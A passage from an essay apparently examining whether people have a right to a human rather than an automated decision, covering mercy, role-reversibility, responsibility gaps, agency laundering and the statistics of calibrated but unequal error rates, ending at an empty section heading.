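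*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a paper that opposes AI judges, draws an analogy to the difference between correlative and causal reasoning. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Similarly, a program might have learned that officials usually waive debts when a letter mentions a death. It would correctly waive the woman's debt, but it might also waive the debt of a man who mentions that a distant acquaintance died ten years ago. The agency could find mistakes like the second decision by testing the program on unusual letters. It is harder to say whether the woman has a complaint if the program never makes such mistakes.

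Kant's example of the shopkeeper suggests that a person who is treated fairly has no further claim to be treated so from the right motive. The shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer a fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the action had no moral worth, yet nobody has wronged the customer. The motive seems to affect how we should judge the shopkeeper more than what the customer can demand.

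Some motives wrong people even when the decision is correct. If a racist judge gives a black defendant the sentence he deserves, but takes satisfaction in punishing him because he is black, the defendant can object to being sentenced by that judge at all. Unlike this judge, however, a machine may merely lack a good reason rather than act on a bad one. A defender of the right has to show that this lack is enough to wrong somebody.

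Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him. Requiring good reasons would also rule out many human decisions. An official who waives debts because her manager wants to clear a backlog shows a debtor no more moral understanding than a program does. According to a talk on OxTalks, a right to a human decision may give us more than we expect, and a right to be judged for the right reasons would certainly be broad.

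### Judges who could be judged

Another argument does not depend on answering these questions about a judge's mind. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. They think this gives judging a feeling of "there but for the grace of god" and makes it part of how a people governs itself. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a deontic reason, one that would still apply if intelligent machines were better than humans by every utilitarian measure.

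The two law professors' main example is the criminal jury. A juror judging a neighbour accused of assault could face the same charge next year before twelve other citizens, so she has a reason to insist on the standard of proof she would want for herself. They argue that this possible reversal of roles explains some of the jury's central features and is one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose for this purpose.

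Jurors can be liable to judgement in a weak sense, that the same law applies to them, or in a strong sense, that they have a realistic chance of finding themselves in the defendant's position. For most of the nineteenth century, American women stood trial before all-male juries. The jurors were subject to the law of murder like anyone else, but none of them would ever be in the position of a mother accused of concealing a birth.

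Professional judges are also subject to the criminal law, so they pass the weak test of role-reversibility. Most would fail the strong test, which requires a realistic chance of being in the defendant's place, because a well-paid lawyer of sixty is unlikely to be tried for burglary. The strong test would therefore count against much of the human judging that role-reversibility is supposed to protect. Passing the weak test is little evidence that judges will have any fellow feeling for the people in front of them.

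A consular officer who decides on visas fails both tests. She will never need a visa to enter her own country, and nobody can deport her from it. Yet few people think it illegitimate for her to decide on a stranger's application. Employees of companies raise a different problem. A loan officer may well be refused a loan herself, which is a kind of reversal, but a bank's customers do not govern themselves through the bank, so the connection with self-rule is missing. The argument fits criminal trials best, and many of the other decisions that a general right would cover fit it badly or not at all.

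Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions the demand for role-reversibility even in trials. He sees this as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which he thinks AI judges might achieve in other ways. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to judgement so that they do not become callous or corrupt, but it does not follow that an AI judge needs the same restraint. Legislators approving a sentencing system, for example, would have a reason to make it humane if they knew it might one day sentence them or their children. But they would be thinking about defendants in general, whereas a juror has to look at a particular one.

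Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A review of their article on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, stresses that a robot cannot experience punishment as a human does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to understand human blame and respond to it appropriately. But a robot could correct its behaviour after being blamed and still have no years of life to lose in prison. Role-reversibility, the condition that a judge could also be a defendant, depends on vulnerability rather than intelligence, so a more capable model would be no closer to meeting it.

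### A chance of mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect role-reversibility with mercy, arguing that people who could stand in the defendant's place are more willing to show it. They also argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle. They trace these ideas through ancient thinkers from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca.

Mercy gives people better than they deserve. Suppose a judge concludes that a robber deserves six years in prison, but gives him five because his mother is dying. This is mercy because the robber would have had no complaint about the sixth year. Mercy differs from what Aristotle called equity, which corrects a general rule when it gives an unjust result in a case its makers did not foresee. Waiving the blameless woman's debt is equity, and she can say that she deserves the waiver.

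Huq considers whether people want a human reviewer because they hope for mercy. He replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right because it is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it. He adds that mercy has become scarce even in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest, as pardons and the mitigating role of juries have declined. He accepts that this decline may be unwise, but does not see why anyone who wanted to revive mercy would begin with algorithms.

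His reply shows that the robber has no right to the year off, but not that he has no right to a judge who could grant it. International law already contains a right of this kind. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, anyone sentenced to death may seek a pardon or commutation, although nobody has a right to receive one. A government that discarded the petitions unread would violate the Covenant, even if it would have rejected every one. A defendant sentenced by a machine that cannot show mercy might similarly complain that the court had taken away his chance of receiving it.

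The chance of mercy supports a right to a human decision only if it is valuable enough to impose duties on others. It plausibly is when someone faces years in prison. It is worth much less to a driver with a parking fine, and a loan applicant is not asking for mercy. Huq notes that officials can sometimes exercise mercy after an algorithm has imposed its decision, so a state might let a system pass sentence and have a human board hear petitions for mercy. The robber would then have a right to a human decision about mercy but not about his sentence. A board with thousands of petitions to read may be a poor substitute for the judge who heard him speak, but that is a reason to give the board more time.

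Whether a machine could be merciful is less clear than Henderson and Brennan-Marquez suggest. If a program took a year off the sentence whenever a defendant's parent was dying, every such defendant could claim the reduction, so it would no longer be mercy. If the program reduced sentences at random, the reductions would only be luck. But a language model could read the robber's plea and recommend five years without choosing at random or following any rule that someone could write down. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, is more cautious than the article and describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice.

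When the judge spares the robber a sixth year in prison, she gives up a claim that belongs to the state, and the state could presumably authorise a program to do the same. A defender might object that showing mercy means giving up something one could rightly demand, and that a program can't demand anything. But the judge has no claim of her own to the sixth year either. The defender therefore has to explain why only a person may give up the state's claim, which has little to do with the program's abilities.

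Mercy can also be unfair. In Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, a sympathetic defendant influenced the federal judges but not the language model. The judges' response looks like a mistake because they were supposed to apply the law, but a judge with discretion over a sentence might call the same response compassion. A judge probably feels "there but for the grace of God" most easily about a defendant who is like her.

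Huq makes a similar point against Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) defends empathy in welfare decisions. He agrees that prejudice is sometimes a failure of empathy. But he thinks that unless front-line officials suddenly become better and fairer, giving them more room for empathy also gives them more room for bias, which is harder to correct than bias in software. He adds that Britain's National Health Service and the American Great Society programmes disprove the idea that better state decisions require immediate human contact. The health service is an odd example, since its patients routinely meet doctors and nurses, but he is right that a kind official can do little for people whom the system as a whole neglects.

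If people have a right to a chance of mercy, they should have an equal chance. Suppose a judge reduces the sentences of one in ten white defendants and one in twenty black defendants with similar cases. The black defendants can all complain that they had half the chance of a reduction, even if none of them can say he deserved one. A court would discover this through system-level oversight, by comparing many sentences, and correcting it might require limiting the judge's discretion.

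### Departing from a rule

Discretion also lets people refuse to apply a rule they think is wrong. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argued that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. In the 1850s, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. A machine built to apply the Fugitive Slave Act would have convicted them. But a century later, all-white juries in the South used the same discretion to acquit white men who had murdered black people.

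Huq sees some value in leaving room for such judgement. Designers of a supervised learning system must specify its goals fully, whereas lawmakers can leave the law's aims partly open when a human will apply it. The law can then change over time, and somebody can second-guess the people who made it. He thinks these benefits may justify having a human decide in particular places, but that a political system can provide for correction elsewhere and need not give each individual a right to a human decision. This seems correct as far as it goes. A defendant prosecuted under an unjust law was owed a just one, and she is lucky if the jury refuses to convict her.

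Removing discretion from one official can also hand it to another. According to *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which restricted American judges' discretion to reduce disparities, unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals instead of going to trial. This overstates the change, because most federal defendants were already pleading guilty before the Act. But the Act could plausibly have encouraged plea deals, because when a sentence follows closely from the charge, the prosecutor largely determines the sentence by choosing the charge.

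Automated sentencing could strengthen this effect, since a prosecutor could run the program before making an offer and show the defendant exactly what sentence he would get if convicted at trial. A person would still decide how long he spent in prison, but it would be the prosecutor in an office rather than a judge in open court. Opponents of the right to a human decision should therefore be careful about claiming that machine sentencing replaces human discretion. They can still argue that the remedy is to supervise prosecutors.

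### How far Huq's concession reaches

Huq's largest concession is that machines should not decide moral questions. He finds such questions in many of the disputes that courts settle, including some about facts. He accepts that a person may have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decides a moral question about her. He would describe it as a complaint that the state used an unsuitable method, not that the result was inaccurate.

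If the concession covers every decision that matters morally, little remains of Huq's thesis. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, count decisions about distributing benefits and burdens as morally salient, which would include decisions about welfare, loans and jobs. Huq needs to distinguish decisions that matter morally from those that require someone to answer a moral question. Refusing a pension to a man of 66 may matter a great deal to him, but the official only has to answer a question about his age.

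One of Huq's own examples shows how the distinction might work. Researchers used machine learning to predict which patients would live long enough to benefit from a hip replacement. The tool could not estimate how much the operation would improve each patient's life, so it could not determine who should have priority among those likely to survive. Even a perfect estimate would leave the moral question of whether a man of 60 in moderate pain, with many years ahead of him, should go before a woman of 80 who can barely walk. But people at the hospital could settle that question in a general policy, without looking at any individual patient, and let software rank the patients.

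This only works if the hospital can say in advance what it wants, and Huq gives a good reason to doubt that lawmakers always can. Anthony Casey and Niblett, two legal scholars, have argued for "micro-directives", exact instructions that software would derive from the law's purpose for each situation. Huq objects that Casey and Niblett assume the law has a single goal, such as efficiency, and that few issues in public law are so simple. A legislature that uses the words "equity and good conscience" also has more than one goal. It wants to protect public money but also to avoid ruining blameless people, and it has left officials to balance the two.

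Huq's own reasoning therefore rules out using the machines he had in mind to decide moral questions that the law leaves open until someone applies it. Suppose the agency finds 10,000 overpayments in a year and 1,500 people ask for a waiver. Software could calculate all 10,000 debts, but a human would have to decide the 1,500 requests. Tests of hardship, good cause and reasonable excuse are common in public administration, so the concession would reserve a large number of decisions for humans, as defenders of the right want.

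Susienka's proposed limit, for decisions that call for someone to bear their moral weight, depends mainly on the stakes and the relationship between the people involved. Huq's concession depends instead on the kind of question the decision-maker has to answer, so it would cover a request to waive a $150 debt but not an application for a $200,000 pension that depends only on a date of birth. It also does not clearly amount to a right to a human decision. It gives the woman a claim to a method that suits the question, and in 2020 only a human decision-maker suited it.

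### What language models change

Huq made this concession for a technical reason. A supervised learning tool learns a function *f*(*x*) that predicts an outcome *y*, and its designers have to specify *y* and supply past examples. A bank can do this because it eventually finds out who repaid, but nothing that happens after a waiver shows whether it was fair. If the agency trained a tool on officials' past decisions instead, *y* would be whether an official would have granted the waiver, and the tool's predictions would reflect the officials' prejudices.

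Huq wrote that nobody in the literature was suggesting that machine learning could answer ethical questions, and he did not expect it to in the foreseeable future. That is out of date, because a language model can address the moral question directly. It can read the woman's letter, weigh her brother's illness against the public cost and explain its answer. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good will have to make their own moral judgements, though it says work on the philosophical and technical questions this raises has barely begun.

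Posner and Saran's experiment supports part of this, but the law in that experiment supplied a correct answer, which "equity and good conscience" does not. Much of the other evidence about AI in courts concerns forecasts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take criminal risk assessment as their central case, and they describe the research as so fragmented that it is hard to tell what is known. Studies of whether a score predicts reoffending cannot show whether a model would decide an agency's waivers well.

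An agency could test that by giving experienced adjudicators 200 waiver decisions, half made by officials and half by a model, and asking them to grade the reasoning and result of each without knowing who or what had made it. If the model's decisions were at least as good, including those on strange and unexpected cases, the agency could no longer say that machines cannot make these decisions well. Huq would then have less to concede, and his case against a general right would be stronger.

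A critic could object that agreement with adjudicators only shows that the model has learned what people tend to approve of. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who made this complaint about a well-known study of people's preferences about whom a driverless car should spare. Harris argued that a preference can be shared by millions and still be immoral. His point is a good warning against settling moral questions by survey, but it applies equally to officials, who also learn their moral views largely from other people. An official can question what she has learned, and the critic would have to show that a model that revises its principles in response to objections is doing something different.

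The objection from incapacity therefore weakens as models improve, at least if it concerns the quality of their decisions. Its defenders can still claim that models reach good verdicts without acting for moral reasons. This claim is harder to test, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but it also brings back the problem of Kant's shopkeeper. If the model waived the woman's debt on grounds that would justify a good official in waiving it, it is not obvious what she has lost.

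Better reasoning does not answer objections based on standing or role, because it does not make a machine a fellow citizen or expose it to punishment. The force of these objections may still change with society. Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity that judges have as human beings, which nobody can take away, from the dignity of their office, which depends on their role and social position and can be diminished. If a judge's standing comes partly from the office, a society might grant that office to a machine, or might find that doing so had diminished it. The objection from role-reversibility is more stable, since it would exclude machines for as long as they could not be punished.

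Technical progress cannot easily defeat the argument from standing, but that argument covers fewer decisions. It is most plausible for criminal trials, where a citizen who condemns another could one day be on trial too. But most of the moral questions Huq conceded arise in places like the overpayments office, and the woman there is asking for a fair answer about $2,400. If a model gives her one, the fact that it could never owe the agency money seems a weak reason to insist that an official decide.

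## Responsibility and democratic control

Suppose a model decides the $2,400 case and everyone else's cases fairly. A defender of the right to a human decision might still worry about a country whose agencies no longer need people to make such decisions. Its government could act against far more citizens at once, and there might be no particular person who answers for the results. Officials and citizens who stopped making hard decisions might lose the ability to make them, and whoever owned the data and the software might gain too much power. These worries concern everyone in the country, including people no machine ever judges.

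Huq takes the worries seriously but thinks they can give the right only "collateral support". The benefits would depend on whether scattered individuals happened to press their claims, and a government that wants the benefits can pursue them more directly.

### Slowing the exercise of power

Automation reduces the work needed for each further use of a power. Suppose a welfare agency has 20 fraud investigators, and each accusation takes one of them eight hours. Together they can make about 4,000 accusations a year, so they have to choose which cases deserve one. Software could send 4,000 letters in a morning. The agency would then have little reason to be selective, a danger that Michigan's MIDAS system illustrates.

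Huq agrees that a right to a human decision would act as friction on the state, but whether friction is desirable depends on what it slows down. His most favourable example is the armed drone. If keeping a person involved meant fewer strikes, without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks one might plausibly speak of an obligation to do so. But this obligation would not work as an individual right, because nobody under a drone can ask for a human to reconsider the strike.

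Friction also slows things that people want. If an official must decide every claim, an agency takes longer to pay those who qualify. To prevent false accusations, the legislature could require documentary evidence or a judge's approval for each accusation, without slowing payments. A right to contest slows an agency only when people object. Many of the people accused through MIDAS never saw its questionnaires, so they could not have slowed it at the start by objecting.

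Another version of the argument is that officials can check a government that needs thousands of them to carry out an unjust policy, because some may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Huq accepts that spreading authority among many people can be valuable, but thinks other institutions can provide the same check. A critic can answer that a bad government will try to capture the courts and the legislature first, and that thousands of officials are harder to replace. The argument is a good reason to keep people in the police, the prisons and the border service. But these officials protect citizens whether or not anyone asks for a human decision, so it supports a staffing rule better than a right that individuals invoke.

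### Concentrated power and scattered individuals

Good predictions require a lot of data and computing power, which governments and large companies have but most people lack. Huq worries that machine learning may widen this imbalance. Its owners might use it to shape people's political preferences, or to regulate their lives more closely than a free society should allow.

He nevertheless thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect individuals to correct the imbalance by each exercising a right, since the same governments and companies can pressure them. He cites fifty years of experience with the rights of criminal suspects, which suggests that a state restricted in one way tends to find another. Privacy law also makes him pessimistic. People value their privacy differently when asked what they would accept to give it up than when asked what they would pay to protect it. They also accept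 small immediate rewards for what may be a permanent loss. Someone who trades personal data for a discount might just as readily give up a human decision for a loan approved in ten minutes.

It is also unclear how the right would redistribute power even if everyone used it. A bank that hired reviewers would still own its data and its model. The largest banks might even benefit, because they can spread the cost of a review department over millions of customers.

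Huq would rather break up concentrations of power or redistribute the gains from them. Legislators can also ban particular uses of AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits some government uses outright. Such a ban applies even if the people it protects have never heard of it.

### Public benefits that individuals secure

Freedom of information is an individual right that helps secure a public good, so Huq's reply is too quick if it means that individual rights are generally a poor way to do this. In Britain, a few journalists asked to see the details of MPs' expenses and won in the High Court in 2008, without first having to organise millions of voters. The following year a newspaper published leaked records, and the scandal ended several political careers.

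Jury trial is a less encouraging example. Its defenders say juries protect everyone by making the state persuade ordinary citizens before it punishes anyone. But only about 2 per cent of American federal defendants went to trial in 2018, and most of the rest pleaded guilty, often because they risked a much longer sentence if a jury convicted them. This fits Huq's point about states finding another way. Still, jury trials affect plea bargains, since both sides consider what a jury would probably do when they negotiate.

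The two rights differ in how much one person's use of them helps others. Once an expense record is public, anyone can read it. If an official quietly reverses one refused claim, usually only the claimant benefits. A right to a human decision would therefore do more for the public if agencies published reviewers' rulings and had to follow them in later cases. Huq similarly argues that judges can develop new rules that guide people's behavior, whereas a machine may refine its classifications without providing such guidance. He adds that other institutions could develop and publish the rules instead.

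Litigation can have the same public effect. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA over a single score led to a ruling on credit scoring for the whole EU, without the support of a movement. But she obtained the ruling by enforcing data protection law in court, not by having a loan officer reconsider her application, so rights that do not guarantee a human decision can also have this effect.

Raz thought benefits to others could add to a right's weight. A journalist's right to protect sources matters so much partly because the public needs the news. The systemic arguments could similarly strengthen a right to a human decision that already had some other basis. They can't supply that basis, because an applicant for a parking permit has no special interest of her own in limiting the power of the state.

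### Who answers for a wrongful refusal

The argument from responsibility seems better suited to an individual right, since a person who has suffered a wrong naturally wants to know who did it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, sets out his reasoning roughly as follows:

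1. People are not responsible for actions they cannot control.
2. The people who make and operate an autonomous machine cannot control its actions.
3. Therefore they are not responsible for its actions or the consequences.

Suppose a woman's housing benefit stops because a faulty data feed has counted one month's wages twice. She falls behind with her rent and loses her flat. Suppose at first the agency has no human reviewers.

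In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish three kinds of responsibility, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain has role responsibility because keeping the ship safe is his job. He has causal responsibility because his drinking helps explain the wreck. He has capacity responsibility if he could control what he did and had access to the relevant facts. On their account, a person is morally liable for an outcome only if all three are present.

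The head of the welfare agency may meet all three conditions. Her job is to see that people receive the benefits they qualify for. She chose to let software stop payments, and reasonable testing would have shown her that it sometimes counted wages twice. She controlled whether the agency used the system, even though she did not control the decision about this woman or know of it. Matthias's second premise is plausible for a machine's individual outputs but much less plausible for the choice to rely on them.

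A responsibility gap might still open in practice. Berber points out that engineers can say they did their best, and legislators can say they approved a system that seemed better than the alternative. With so many people involved, each may feel that the result was not their doing, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. But this is a prediction about how people will behave, and it applies to any large bureaucracy. The government could address the problem by naming in advance one official who must answer for all the system's mistakes. That official could explain the refusal, apologise and arrange compensation without having read the file beforehand.

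Some philosophers doubt that every responsibility gap is bad. Earlier writers had argued that a machine can spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that gaps are sometimes welcome even where no one faces a tragic choice or such a burden. Even if this is true, the woman who lost her flat still needs somebody to put things right, and the agency can owe her that whether or not anyone deserves blame.

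### When a reviewer takes the blame

Now suppose the woman can ask for a human reviewer, who has eight minutes for her case. His screen shows that her income was over the limit but not how the software calculated it. He confirms the refusal and signs the letter. He had a duty to review the case, and his decision helps explain why she lost her flat. But he could not see the payroll records, so he lacks capacity responsibility.

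He may get the blame anyway. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because he protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain* was arguably in a similar position when the navy charged him after sailors lost track of which station was steering the ship.

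Without a reviewer, the woman's complaint would have gone straight to the head of the agency. With one, the head can answer that a trained official checked the case, which is true but misleading. Rubel and colleagues call this kind of evasion "agency laundering", by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. Someone launders their agency when they

1. are morally responsible for some matter,
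2. give another person, a process or a machine a causal role in it,
3. credit that person or thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
4. thereby obscure how far they caused the result themselves, and
5. as a result fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. He hands the decision to a committee that he has filled with people who also want to abolish it. When the teachers complain, he says that the committee decided.

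The head of the welfare agency does much the same if she uses the eight-minute review to deflect questions about the data feed. Rubel and colleagues say that people can launder agency through a human in the loop just as well as through a machine. They also think a company can launder agency by appealing to the responsibility gap. Suppose a manufacturer sells a learning toy without testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the manufacturer then says that nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn, it draws attention away from its own decision to sell the toy.

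Schools in Houston, Texas, used a statistical model to identify ineffective teachers and dismissed some of them. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues object that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, so the teachers received a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs. Individual scores were also hard to check, because they depended on one another and recalculating one meant recalculating them all.

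Delegating a decision does not always launder agency. If the head of department honestly believes that a committee should settle the curriculum, he only has to account for setting it up. Similarly, an agency might adopt a risk tool because its officials' assessments were arbitrary, admit the tool's faults, and take responsibility for the choice. Rubel and colleagues also conclude that the court in the *Loomis* case did not launder its agency, because the judge gave reasons for the sentence that did not depend on the COMPAS score. They recognise that he might have chosen those reasons to fit the score, which would be hard for others to detect.

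A reviewer with more time and evidence does add to accountability. Suppose he has forty minutes and the woman's payslips, and carelessly overlooks the duplicate wages. He now deserves blame for the review, while the head of the agency still has to answer for the feed. The woman has one more person to hold to account, but the good chance that he would spot the mistake was more valuable to her. Human review therefore adds to accountability only under the conditions that make it worth having for other reasons.

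It also gives an account to too few people. Rubel and colleagues describe agency laundering as a general problem, because taxpayers and other claimants have a legitimate interest in how the agency uses its power. They would learn nothing from a conversation between the woman and her reviewer.

### People who stop deciding

Susienka thinks that people who hand grave decisions to AI degrade their own dignity as well as that of the person judged. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy requires every mature person to take part in forming the values that govern their common life. He thought that people who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Susienka extends his idea to software that works out our interests from our data and acts for us. She fears that such software would leave us feeling detached from what our society does.

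Building on Spaulding's argument, she also argues that having to apply a law to particular people keeps open the question of whether the law is a good one. A judge who must send a nineteen-year-old to prison for ten years for a minor theft may start to doubt the law and say so in public. A computer system could impose the same sentence a thousand times without anyone having that experience.

This seems a real loss, but a right held by defendants is a strange way to prevent it. If the harm falls on the judge, it is hard to see why the defendant should be able to claim or waive the protection. If it falls on society, the capacity for responsibility is another public good, and Huq's reply applies again. Dewey's ideal also concerns taking part in making the rules. A town that automated parking permits and let its residents debate who should get them would involve more people than a town where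 two clerks decided each application.

The loss of skill is a more practical worry. Susienka notes that using AI to relieve delays discourages institutions from hiring and training people. If nobody at an agency has ever decided a claim, the staff may be unable to tell when the software is wrong. But the agency could keep them in practice by having them decide a random 2 per cent of claims, without giving claimants a right to a human decision. For an agency that handles a million claims a year, this would take about four full-time officials if they spent twenty minutes on each claim.

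Berber suggests that if machines eventually made fewer bad decisions than we do, we would have to choose between a world with less harm and a world in which people remain moral agents. She compares this to an old explanation of why God permits evil, which is that a world with free will is better than one without it, despite the harm people do. If we chose less harm, we might become what philosophers call moral patients, to whom good and bad things happen but who no longer act for themselves.

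She thinks we could decide case by case, automating decisions where doing so would save hundreds of lives and refusing where it would only save money. She also argues that handing over moral decisions has a precedent, because the law already forbids people to take justice into their own hands. The comparison is imperfect, since a person who gives up private revenge leaves the decision to a human judge, so moral agency is transferred rather than lost.

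Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that decision-makers who know they misjudge when to rely on AI should commit in advance to deferring to it.

Berber's dilemma leaves out the people who would be harmed by keeping human agency. If judges give excessive sentences to six more defendants in every 100 than a system would, those six are harmed so that judges can exercise their moral agency, and they gain little from it themselves. A judge could hardly tell one of them that he must serve two extra years so that she does not lose the habit of responsibility. The argument is more convincing where human decisions do little extra harm, or where the people harmed have agreed to it.

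### Justice without individual claims

Defenders of the right may have noticed real problems but chosen the wrong remedy. Eggert (2024), a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested something like this in a lecture at Magdalen College. Her OxTalks abstract lists dignity, moral understanding and democratic values as possible grounds for the right. On the democratic account, human decisions would both help people exercise democratic values and be part of exercising them, much as voting is both a way to choose good leaders and part of governing ourselves.

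Eggert thought justifying the right was possible but surprisingly difficult. She also warned that the right might give us more than we expect, and the democratic argument for it is an example. If citizens are entitled to decisions from people who answer to the public, they can object, perhaps rightly, when a private contractor's employee refuses claims by following a secret manual, even though a human made the decision.

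Finally, Eggert suggested that broader principles of justice, which cannot be reduced to individual rights, may often achieve more of what the right's supporters want. She does not seem to have published the full argument. As of 1 December 2026, the publication list in Stanford University's profile, *Linda Eggert*, included no paper on the right. The closest titles concern autonomous harm and human control of military systems. The profile *Linda Eggert* by AI2050, the research programme that funds her, includes the right in her project on delegating decisions to AI.

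In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, she separated reasons based on consequences, such as accountability, from the idea that people are beings about whom another person should make certain decisions. She also said that some things may be worth doing ourselves even if AI could do them better, such as governing ourselves and writing our wedding vows. These examples support citizens making their own laws more clearly than they support having an official process each claim. Vows matter because of who makes them, but a claimant doesn't make the decision about her benefit, whether an official or an AI does.

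Eggert's abstract does not say which principles she has in mind, but the case of the woman who lost her flat suggests one. A state might adopt the principle that nobody should lose their home because of an unresolved dispute over benefits, and keep paying the benefits until the dispute ends. This would have helped the woman more than an eight-minute review. If the state also delayed evictions whenever a benefit stopped, it would protect people who never complained.

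If the agency ignores the principle and the woman has no claim of her own, she has to hope that an auditor or a minister notices. The agency might not repair the data feed until the following spring, when another tenant would be living in her flat. Principles that aim at a fair system can be satisfied by improving it for the future, but she needs a remedy for what has already happened. Even in Michigan, reform followed a class action by people the state had accused.

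Opponents of a right to a human decision can accept all this and give her other individual claims. She could be entitled to accurate records, continued payments during a dispute and compensation for her losses. None of these requires a human to decide her case, as long as the agency admits its mistake.

If the agency denies the mistake, someone has to decide between it and the woman. The reviewer is human but works for the agency, and she most needs someone independent of it. A machine might not be independent either, because the state would probably choose or license it, and the state is a party to the dispute. Judges also owe their posts to the state, but they sometimes rule against the governments that appointed them. This is a good reason to keep human judges available to people who accuse the state of wronging them, at least until machines can be shown to be as independent. The woman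 would need such a judge just as much if a clerk had stopped her benefit, so her claim to one does not depend on automation.

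## What could replace a general right

Anyone who rejects a general right to a human decision still has to say what should protect people from bad automated ones. Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" to provoke discussion, and leaves a fuller account for later.

For Huq, a well-calibrated tool must at least avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's common standards of performance, which is not what statisticians mean by "calibrated". He says more work is needed to describe when a tool also respects due process, privacy and equality. Catherine Taylor could have used this right to complain that the housing authority relied on a shoddy background check, without showing that an official had a duty to review her file.

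Common standards are a weak test if the whole industry is careless. In a 1932 American case, tug owners who had lost barges in a storm pointed out that few tugs carried the radios that would have warned them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because an entire trade can lag behind what is sensible. A court enforcing Huq's right would have to be just as willing to find that a whole industry's software was bad.

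### Accurate scores and unequal errors

Calibration in the statistical sense is more exact and easier to test. It requires, for example, that about 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 have the predicted outcome. But an agency can meet this requirement perfectly and still make many more mistakes about one group than another.

Suppose a welfare agency scores claimants on the risk that they will fail to report earnings, and withholds payments from anyone who scores above 0.5 until they send in payslips. The claimants fall into two groups of 1,000. Everyone scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are accurate in both groups.

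| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.8, whom the agency flags | 500 | 200 |
| People who score 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, would fail to report earnings | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, would report honestly | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would fail to report earnings | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged, would report honestly | 400 | 640 |
| Share of honest people flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5.9% (40 of 680) |

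Although a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone, an honest claimant in the first group is more than three times as likely as one in the second to have her payments held back. The agency also misses half of the people in the second group who will fail to report earnings, compared with a fifth in the first.

The difference arises because failing to report earnings is more common in the first group. Let *p* be the share of a group who will do it, *v* the share of flagged people who will do it, and *t* the share of those who will do it whom the agency flags. The share of honest people whom the agency wrongly flags is then

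*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

In the example, *v* is 0.8 for both groups, but *p* is 0.5 in the first and 0.32 in the second. If flags are equally reliable in both groups but *p* differs, the agency cannot equalise both *t* and the rate of wrongful flags unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a standard called equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same across groups.

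The agency could reduce wrongful flags in the first group to 5.9 per cent by flagging only 147 of its 500 high scorers, chosen at random. It would then catch 24 per cent of those in that group who will fail to report earnings, compared with 50 per cent in the other group. People with identical scores would also be treated differently. A real dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. The tool's maker answered that a high score was about as reliable for both groups.

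An official who judged all 2,000 claimants by hand would also have to choose which inequality to accept, unless she never made a mistake, so the need for this choice is not a reason to prefer human decisions. Calibration does not settle the choice, and Huq did not define the "equality" in his proposal. A legislature could decide the question in public for all claimants at once, and an auditor could then check whether the agency followed that decision.

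Audits have trouble with small groups. Suppose an auditor finds that a tool wrongly refused 5 of the 50 eligible claimants who are deaf and over sixty. The true rate of wrongful refusals for such claimants could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent, so the auditor cannot say whether they fare much worse than everyone else. Ferrara proposes tests that adjust to the size of the group and show when there is too little data to tell. He also warns that a model can favour a group on one fact and penalise it on another, so the group's overall results look fair.

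### Two kinds of appeal

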